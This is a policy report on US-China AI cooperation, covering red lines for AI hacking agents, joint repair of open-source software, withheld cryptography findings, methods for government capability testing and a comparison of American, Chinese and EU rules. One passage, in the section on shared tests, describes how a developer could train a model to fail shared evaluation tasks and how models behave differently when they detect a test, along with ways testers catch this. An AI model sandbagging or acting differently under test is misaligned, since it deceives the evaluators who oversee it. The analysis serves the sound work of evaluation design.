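This line would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to cyber operations. Both governments have already endorsed human control over military AI. Commanders have their own reason to want it, because an agent that spreads into the wrong network could start an unintended crisis.

A workable text might read, "A named official must approve each target before an AI agent enters it." This is more precise than requiring that a human be "involved". It would still let an agent take thousands of steps inside an approved target, and let defensive software block an intruder without waiting for approval. Militaries might object that an agent sometimes has to pass through other computers to reach its target, and that nobody can list these in advance.

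A breach of this line would be almost impossible to detect from outside, because the victim sees only an intruder and the record of who approved the intrusion is on the attacker's computers. The line would have to be a parallel commitment. Neither the UN norms nor China's vulnerability rules require a human decision.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial channel between the two countries, has proposed that they monitor the activity of AI agents in real time under a joint framework. That could supply some of the missing evidence, but it is hard to imagine either government letting the other watch its hacking operations. Monitoring commercial agents is more realistic. If a company's agent attacked a foreign network by mistake, records showing that nobody had chosen the target would help the company's government explain the accident.

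#### Shared repair of open-source software

The two governments could agree to help repair the open-source software that both countries use, instead of forbidding something. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six people from unofficial AI safety dialogues, to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials thought talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new models to close flaws in open-source software. The survey was tiny and the participants came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but they have watched many such talks fail.

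The idea fits the UN norm that states should encourage the reporting of vulnerabilities and share available remedies. It also doesn't require either side to trust the other's motives, because programmers can inspect a repair before accepting it.

The difficulty arises before a flaw is fixed, when only a few people know about it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very dangerous flaw in Log4j, software used in a great many products, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry. Chinese law lets a researcher warn the maker of a product, but a joint team that passed unpublished flaws between American and Chinese experts would probably need an exemption.

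American officials would worry that Chinese intelligence services might learn of a flaw before anyone fixes it. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry, since US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own operations.

Instead of forming a joint team, each government could ask its AI companies to report flaws directly to the people who maintain the software, and both could pay for the repairs, as Anthropic did on a small scale through Glasswing. A government would break the agreement by secretly telling its companies to hold a flaw back. Most such breaches would go unnoticed, but each repaired flaw would still make both countries safer. This is the most promising of the four candidates, largely because it is useful even if the other side cheats a little.

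### What governments held back in December 2026

Governments and companies are much less open about a flaw when nobody can repair it quickly. One example is cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or even the exact dates of their discoveries.

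Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how Mythos helped to attack HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that, in the week of the December announcements, Anthropic also published work that weakens the mathematics behind two new encryption standards but offers no practical way to break them. The company seems to withhold only the attacks that might threaten someone now.

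The US government published a remedy for the weaknesses without disclosing them. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American ones, told operators of sensitive systems to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for this cryptography. The NSA and two other American offices added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

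Some organisations learned more than the public. The head of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that "we were briefed on something", and British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

Partial disclosure can mislead people. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal (2026) writes that many people took the warning to mean that current encryption was no longer safe, and the price of bitcoin fell. He still considers the coordination between the companies and the government a good sign.

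How far the government went is disputed. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and then leave it to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and adds that the companies had told the government they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. It was unclear whether all of the companies had stopped. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

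One fear among American intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, was that China could steal the work. That is a good argument for better security at the companies, but a weaker one for stopping the work. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Chinese models are already doing related work. They helped to find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese standards, 25 of them critical, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory found weaknesses in three proposals and notified the designers. These were experimental systems, so the Chinese researchers had less reason for secrecy.

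If the NSA's behavior was typical, a government that finds a flaw in technology the whole world uses will tell its rivals what to install, but not what is wrong. That would often be enough for open-source software, where both countries can install the same fix. It helps less in cryptography, because China is choosing its own new standards and published 119 candidates only in September. The head of Cloudflare advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption. China's current national standard for such encryption, SM2, uses elliptic curves. If he is right, Chinese banks may need to replace SM2 before their government has chosen a successor.

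## Can two governments test models to a common standard?

Two governments have a common standard if their testers, working separately on the same model, would agree on whether it crosses a given line. Sharing a list of questions is not enough. In 2024 American, British and Singaporean government testers gave one model the same public reading test, and the highest score was more than nine points above the lowest. Because they worked for friendly governments, they could easily compare notes to find out why. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing models before release. American and Chinese officials would probably show each other much less.

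### From a feared attack to a verdict

An evaluation of a dangerous capability starts with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm and how an AI model could help. Suppose two governments fear that someone with ordinary computer skills could use a model to break into a hospital's network. If one tester has that person in mind and the other is thinking of a foreign intelligence service, they will choose different tasks, and their scores will have little to do with each other. So they have to agree on the attacker, the target and the kind of help before anything else. A shared scale makes this easier. In a joint report on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a British scale with seven levels of skill, from no cybersecurity skill at all to that of a well-resourced state. (US AISI was the earlier name of CAISI.)

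The tester then turns the threat model into tasks. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a copy of a computer system. A program can check the string, so nobody disputes whether the model succeeded. Two testers can use different tasks if they cover the same skills and are equally difficult, but difficulty is hard to match. British experts rated each task by judgement. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which records how long the first successful human team took on each one (from two minutes to about 25 hours). A model may also have seen the answers to public tasks during training, a problem known as contamination. Secret tasks mostly avoid this, but the other government can't check how difficult they are.

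Test results also depend on the language of the tasks. If American testers ask questions in English and Chinese testers ask them in Chinese, a model trained mostly on English may appear less capable in the Chinese tests. Judging the answers also takes local knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, notes that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another.

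The next step is elicitation, in which the tester writes prompts, gives the model tools such as a programming environment, and decides how long it may work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, recommends identical scoring in every case. It allows different prompts when the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Two governments need to match the effort, including the tools, the running time and the number of attempts. They also have to agree on whether the model's safeguards are switched on, and they should run the same copy of the model, since some providers serve versions that perform worse than the original.

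Testers who keep adjusting their prompts can overestimate a model's ability. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the tasks and saving the rest for the final score. If the American testers did this but the Chinese testers adjusted their prompts on the same tasks they used for the final score, the Chinese score would probably be too high, even if both teams put in equal effort.

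Scoring rules can change a verdict even when everyone agrees on what the model did. On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts, but it solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. If the danger threshold were 30%, the choice between these two scoring rules would decide whether the model crossed it. Counting any success in ten makes more sense for an attacker who can keep trying than for one whose first failure sets off an alarm. Written plans and explanations also need a grader, which is often another AI model, so the two governments would need the same grader or evidence that both graders agree with human experts.

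Two governments that use the same threshold and the same test data could still reach opposite verdicts unless they also agree on how to treat uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on other questions of the same kind could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. A cautious government might call a model dangerous if the top of its range is over the threshold, while a less cautious one might do so only if the bottom is.

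Last, the tester writes a report, which should give the model version, settings, tools, number of attempts and margin of error so that the other government can see where the methods differed. NAAIMES also wants testers to keep complete logs of what the model received and produced. Anyone who reads the logs will notice if a tool was broken for half the tasks, which an average score would not reveal.

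### Joint tests by the United States and Britain

In 2024 the UK and the US signed a deal to share information and develop evaluations together, according to The Logic. Later that year their AI safety institutes tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the test reports show in detail how two close allies carried out the testing.

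The tests were "joint" in a limited sense. Each institute ran its own, and the staff helped each other to improve the methods and interpret the findings. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, called the o1 tests "separate but complementary". In cybersecurity the Americans used the 40 Cybench tasks. The British used 47 others, 32 of them private. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts:

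| Model | Tester and tasks | Result | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK, tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK, tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US, Cybench | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK, tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |

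In US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 was ahead of the best comparison model in the American test and behind it in the British one, but the sets of tasks were small. In most areas, the British testers put o1 within the margin of error of the best comparison models. The American testers also noticed that the three tasks only o1 solved were all about cryptography, so a set with fewer cryptography tasks could easily have produced a different ranking.

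Elicitation may also have mattered. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, and they adapted their software to help it recover from errors. The published margins of error don't account for how much different adaptations would have changed the scores. Even a single institute may get different scores when it tests the same model twice. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench tasks when the US institute first tested it, and 14 when the institute ran it again as a comparison for o1.

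Outsiders can't compare the biology results, because UK AISI did not publish its own in either report, though it may well have shown them to the Americans. The US institute gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. With programming tools, the model did slightly better than human experts on DNA and protein sequences, but it was well behind them at planning how to clone DNA and at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

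Dividing the work let the two institutes test more than either could have alone. But they had no cyber tasks in common, so these tests are poor evidence of whether an American and a British tester would reach the same verdict.

### Three institutes, one model

A larger group tried something closer to that experiment in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The teams chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about the model.

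One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason in steps. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams then exchanged their code and the model's outputs, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and in the length limits they set for the model's responses. A response cut off before the final answer is marked wrong, even if the model could have solved the problem. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

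The other disagreement remained. On the reading test, SQuAD2.0, Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7. The Americans had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Chance can't explain the gap between the American and British scores, because both teams reported a margin of error of less than half a point. There was no mistake to correct. The network recommended reporting the spread of scores under different methods. That is good science, but it would not help an official who had to decide whether the model was above a threshold of 80.

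In February 2025 the network moved on to tests involving languages and hacking. It tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts in ten languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, and 40 hacking tasks for AI agents.

The next exercise, in July 2025, tested only agents, which take many steps with tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* covers two groups of tests. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. They disagreed with one model's grades in about 23% of cases and with the other's in about 28%. In most languages the AI grades were too lenient.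 Two governments using graders like these could easily disagree about an agent that had done the same thing in both tests.

Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the other group, on cybersecurity. They started from the same settings and then varied them. Making the models' output more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. A single compulsory setting could therefore make one model look worse than it is, which supports the network's view that the prompts and settings need not be identical. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes, though the testers warned that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens. The models had also run into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.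 Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

### What the institutes have done since

The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The name no longer includes the word "safety", but the members kept working on tests. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

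The Trump administration has stayed in the network and influenced it considerably. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's guidance builds on CAISI's draft on automated benchmarks. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and for "gold-standard measurement science". That is a narrow, technical case for international cooperation, and probably the only kind this administration would also make to China.

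The members published what they agreed on that month in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Although they are allies, they left some questions open, including how much testers should tell each other. In July they met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). CAISI and UK AISI have also written a joint paper on how to analyse logs.

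The guidance covers automated testing of models on existing sets of tasks. It leaves out human uplift trials, safeguard tests, expert assessments, and much of what is specific to testing agents. A red line on biological weapons or hacking would depend mostly on those kinds of tests. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it doesn't help anyone decide which score is dangerous. The members want to work on agents next. Ten friendly governments have taken nearly two years to write down good practice for the simplest kind of test, and the United States and China would be starting with far less trust.

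### Ten successes or seventeen

Suppose the United States and China agree that a model is dangerous if it can do at least 30% of a certain class of hacking tasks. Each government writes its own 50 tasks. The American tester counts 10 successes, or 20%, and the Chinese tester counts 17, or 34%, so only the Chinese government would classify the model as dangerous.

Before anyone alleges cheating, the two sides should ask how often chance would produce a gap this large. The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly the size of a typical chance error. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which gives 5.7 percentage points for the American result and 6.7 for the Chinese one. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(5.7² + 6.7²), or about 8.8 points. The 14-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Two testers measuring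 the same ability would see a gap at least this large about one time in nine, so chance is a plausible explanation.

Neither tester could give a verdict, because both 95% confidence intervals include 30%. The interval is about 11% to 33% for the American result and about 22% to 48% for the Chinese one.

Suppose each government has 200 tasks and the rates stay the same, so the counts are 40 and 68. Four times as many tasks halve the standard error, so the same gap is now about 3.2 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 comparisons, so there must be some real difference between the two tests.

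Unequal elicitation could be that difference. In the 50-task example, both testers might use the same tasks, of which the model can solve ten quickly and another seven in about 80 steps, but not the rest. If the American tester stops every run after 60 steps and the Chinese tester allows 100, the counts will be 10 and 17 every time. Adding more tasks of the same kind would shrink the standard error and make both governments surer of verdicts that still conflict. They would have to discover that their step limits differ, which they could do in a minute if both reports stated the limits.

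The number of attempts can have the same effect. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows ten will usually record a success.

Another good reason for two governments to share at least some tasks is that the testers can compare results task by task, which makes a disagreement easier to interpret. If the Chinese tester's 17 successes include all ten of the American ones, the results differ on seven tasks, always in the same direction. If the two methods were equally good and the differences were luck, that would happen only about once in 64 times. So counts of 10 and 17 are weak evidence of a real difference when the tasks are separate, but fairly strong evidence when the tasks are the same and the successes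 overlap in this way.

### What rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss four risks of working with a rival. The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opening to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They judge that evaluations are harder to cooperate on than written protocols or research on verification, but they don't advise against trying.

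"Evaluations" is a very broad category, though, and some parts are much safer to share than others. From least to most risky, the order is roughly this:

| What to share | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and report formats | A common scale of attacker skill | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Statistical methods | Rules on margins of error and numbers of tasks | Almost none |
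| Harmless stand-in tasks | School maths, old hacking competitions | Developers train on them, so the scores lose their meaning |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts and software that get more out of a model | The rival uses them to improve its own models |
| Real dangerous tasks | Detailed questions about making a weapon | They teach the rival, or a thief, what to build |
| Access to unreleased models | Testing before release | Theft or tampering |

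The two governments could start on vocabulary and report formats at once. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, writing down what experts on both sides already know reveals no secrets. States and companies do, however, try to shape international standards to their own advantage. CAISI has a template for evaluation reports, and the NAAIMES guidance is public, so Chinese testers can use both without negotiation. They may be less willing to adopt them officially, since Chinese experts object to frameworks that the United States has defined alone. A bilingual glossary that both sides wrote together would avoid that objection. Statistical methods are even easier to agree on, because the formula for a standard error is the same in both countries.

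The obvious first step is for an American and a Chinese team to repeat the network's 2024 exercise on harmless tasks. They could separately test an old open-weight model on a public benchmark, then exchange code and logs. Neither side would reveal much, and they would learn whether their testers can resolve a disagreement. Tests in several languages would suit this especially well, since each country has native speakers whom the other needs. In the 2024 exercise, Llama did better in English than in any of the other 13 languages the Americans tried. But teams that agree on school maths might still disagree about hacking, where results depend much more on tools and running time.

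Testers in the two countries may already be getting similar results. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings on extreme risks resembled his company's. This is encouraging, but a general resemblance is much weaker evidence than two sets of logs from the same model.

Cooperation between rivals becomes much harder when it involves elicitation. The American, British and Singaporean teams explained their different scores by showing each other exactly how they had tested. A rival may not want to share its methods, because a method that raises a model's test score can also make the model more useful outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. Singer wants the US government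 to work with the companies to prepare for the talks, so that it does not give away commercial secrets by accident.

As a compromise, the two sides could keep their prompts secret but disclose how many steps and attempts they allowed, which tools they supplied, and how many hours their staff spent improving the prompts. This would settle some disagreements but leave others unexplained. It would have exposed the different length limits in the maths test and the step-by-step reasoning in the reading test, but not the different ways the programs picked out answers, which somebody had to read the code to find.

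Sharing real dangerous tasks is even harder, because of the same secrecy that limits biological testing. ISED recommends that testers withhold such material from the public and instead describe how they made and checked it, perhaps with a few invented examples. Governments could exchange similar descriptions. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, proposes separate tiers for information that can be public, information for trusted experts only, and information that should stay private. Both schemes rely on a group of trusted people, and ISED gives the members of the network, which does not include China, as an example. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should withhold some categories of information even from their own network.

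Technology might eventually reduce the need for trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure test environments, in which a tester can run questions on a model without revealing them, but find in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that current methods do not adequately protect testers' secrets. If a Chinese company ran a secret American biology test on its own computers, the company could probably read the questions.

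Access to unreleased models is the riskiest item. Seeing more of a model's inner workings allows better tests, but it also makes the model easier to steal or tamper with. The two governments can do much of their testing without such access, because either can download an open-weight model and test it as thoroughly as it likes. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, but the best American ones are closed. China therefore has more to gain from access than the United States does, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such access off the agenda entirely.

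### Could shared tests help a rival to build or hide a capability?

Developers can also use a test to build the capability it measures. A precise set of attack tasks, for example, lets developers who want a model that is good at hacking check whether each new version is better. Bucknall and colleagues take this risk seriously, but they doubt that cooperation on evaluations would directly advance the most capable models. Sharing tests would probably help a rival little in cybersecurity, where Cybench and other public benchmarks already exist and large companies write their own. It could help more with biological weapons, because a good set of secret tasks contains knowledge that the rival may not have.

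A rival could also use the tests to hide what its models can do. Contamination normally raises scores, since most developers want their models to look capable. But a developer who wants a model to look harmless could train it to fail the shared tasks while it remains able to do similar ones. Models can also behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test, and NAAIMES warns that a model may do this without mentioning it. This would be easier to exploit for a developer who knows the test's format well.

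Testers can make such tricks harder by withholding some tasks from developers. ISED proposes this as a check on ordinary contamination, but it can also help detect deliberately low scores. If a model solves 5% of the shared tasks and 40% of equally hard tasks that its developer has never seen, the tester has good reason to be suspicious. With an open-weight model, the tester can also try to reveal a hidden ability by training the model further.

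These precautions would fail if a government tested only its own closed models and reported dishonestly. But a government could mislead others even without shared tests. It could make little effort to elicit a model's capabilities, count ten successes in 50, and truthfully report 20%. A common standard might make that result more convincing than it deserves to be, unless the standard also required each side to state its tools, step limits and number of attempts.

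## How far do American and Chinese rules match, and could either side check the other?

American and Chinese rules are more alike in the dangers they name than in what they require of companies. Texts in both countries now list AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. But the US government tests models for hacking ability, in secret and only if the developer agrees, while China's required tests mostly cover what a chatbot may say. Either side can check the other's open-weight models by downloading them, but it can check much less of what happens inside the other's companies and almost nothing of what happens inside its ministries.

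### What each government asks of developers

The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation from AI developers, though some states impose legal requirements. The main federal text is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

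The order's testing provisions concern only hacking, so they would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the testing will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

A few companies accepted the resulting framework in August. The administration did not plan to publish it, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking Trump to release the framework. The secrecy also complicates the talks with China, because American officials can't tell their Chinese counterparts what score worries them without revealing classified information.

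CAISI tests models under separate voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, is broader and vaguer. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent board members review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce these promises, which Trump called "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Deadlines followed in December. Each company should have a safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards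 for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The state laws are binding. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and Illinois's main duties start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that all three define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish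 a framework for managing these risks and report on each new model before deploying it.

China's binding rules start from a different worry. Since August 2023, any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to follow a set of interim measures. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 set out how to do the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion and discrimination to breaches of copyright. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. (It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it ought to answer.)

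These are the most exact public pass marks in either country's rules, and most of them have little to do with weapons. For weapons, China has guidance in its AI Safety Governance Framework, neither version of which is binding. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in more detail and adds a rubric for grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as more like a declaration of principles.

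The European Union is a useful third case because its AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply and names four such risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

| | US federal order and Accord | California, New York and Illinois | China | EU AI Act and code of practice |
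|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Order: hacking ability. Accord: models that enter systems they should not | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Binding rules: illegal content, discrimination, infringement of rights. Framework 2.0 adds weapons and loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
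| Tests required | None. The classified benchmark is voluntary | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Questions about content and refusals, before public launch | Evaluations for the four risks, before release |
| Who tests | NSA and other agencies; CAISI by agreement | The developer. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | The company or a firm it hires, with a review by regulators | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
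| What companies report | Whatever they agree with the government | Public frameworks and model reports; serious incidents within 72 hours (15 days in California) | Assessment results, in a filing with the regulator | A framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office; serious incidents |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations in New York and Illinois | Orders to correct or suspend the service; fines under other laws | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

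The penalties differ widely. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the highest fine in Illinois for a repeated violation is 0.03% of that revenue, while the European maximum is 3%. China can suspend a service, which is probably more frightening than either fine to a Chinese company that earns most of its money at home.

The rules also cover different models. The three states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes. A common way to estimate the number is to multiply six by the parameters that the model uses at a time and by the tokens in its training text. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

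6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Newer models generally take more, but a developer that trains efficiently can build a strong model and stay below both thresholds. The states also reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a very dangerous model would be exempt from them. China's registration rules use no such threshold, because they apply to public services rather than to powerful models.

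### The same word in two languages

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for a wide range of problems. The Carnegie Endowment notes the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on the risks of information content, which appear in Framework 2.0 alongside weapons. In the US, the Congressional Research Service describes a shift under Trump from "AI safety", which includes making systems follow human values, to "AI security", which means protecting them from threats such as cyberattacks. If the two governments issued a joint statement on "AI safety", Chinese officials could reasonably apply it to political rumours, while American officials could apply it to software flaws.

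"Controllable" is even more ambiguous. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted by China Daily, describes the goal of Framework 2.0 as keeping the technology under human control, which he connects with national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. In Chinese industrial policy, "secure and controllable" technology has also long meant technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for national security systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", meaning systems that do what American officials tell them to. A perfectly obedient model that a Chinese company runs on Nvidia chips would be controllable in the American sense, but a Chinese planner worried about export controls might not consider it controllable.

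American and Chinese rules don't even share a definition of "frontier model." California's definition depends on the amount of training, while the federal order's depends on a secret hacking score. China's registration rules don't use the category at all. Before the September meetings, Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms like this one, according to Quartz. Without a shared definition, neither government can say which companies a promise covers.

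Negotiators can avoid some of these problems by describing the harm instead of using a general term. "Models that help people make biological weapons" is easier to translate than "unsafe models", although it still needs a test to identify which models fit the description.

### Three ways to bring the rules closer

#### A common technical standard

Under a common standard, each government would still decide for itself how to respond to a test result. California already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, according to CalMatters's summary of the bill. If an international body adopted a method for measuring how much a model helps novices, those developers would have to say whether they used it, without a vote in Congress. TC260 could adopt the same method as a Chinese standard.

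Common report formats, statistics and harmless tests are within reach for the two sides. A common threshold is much further away. The American threshold is classified, and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a number they aren't allowed to see. In August, the US government was also still negotiating with companies over the metrics and how to disclose the results, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

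#### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition is out of reach for now, for reasons more practical than political. The US government does not approve models, so China would have no approval to recognise. China registers chatbots, which is a form of approval, but registration mostly checks that they handle forbidden content correctly. An American official would learn little from this about whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus.

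Recognition also works best when it removes a cost from trade. Fortune (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so American companies have little to gain from easier entry into the Chinese market.

American states show how demanding recognition is even inside one country. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's own rules if the standard is substantially equivalent. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it must match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and on independent audits, while California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting. No federal standard currently meets the Illinois test, since the federal framework is voluntary and the Accord has no legal force. (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving it some.)

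A narrow kind of recognition, covering a single report, might work sooner. If a Chinese institute published a full report on an open-weight model, along with the test logs, an American tester could repeat part of the work and accept the rest. Either side could withdraw that recognition at any time.

#### Separate rules with the same aim

The most realistic option is for each country to write its own rules against the same danger, which applies the parallel approach that Matt Sheehan recommends to domestic law. This has already happened to some extent, since the state laws and Framework 2.0 both name weapons of mass destruction. But China does not require testing for them, and the United States has no national requirement.

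China could add a short set of questions about weapons to the assessment that companies already do before they register. The regulator would need experts to write the questions, but it would not need a new law. The same step is harder in the United States, because the federal order rules out compulsory approval and diplomats in Washington can't promise anything on behalf of California. But they may not have to, because they could describe what the largest American companies already have to do under state law. The three state laws are nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

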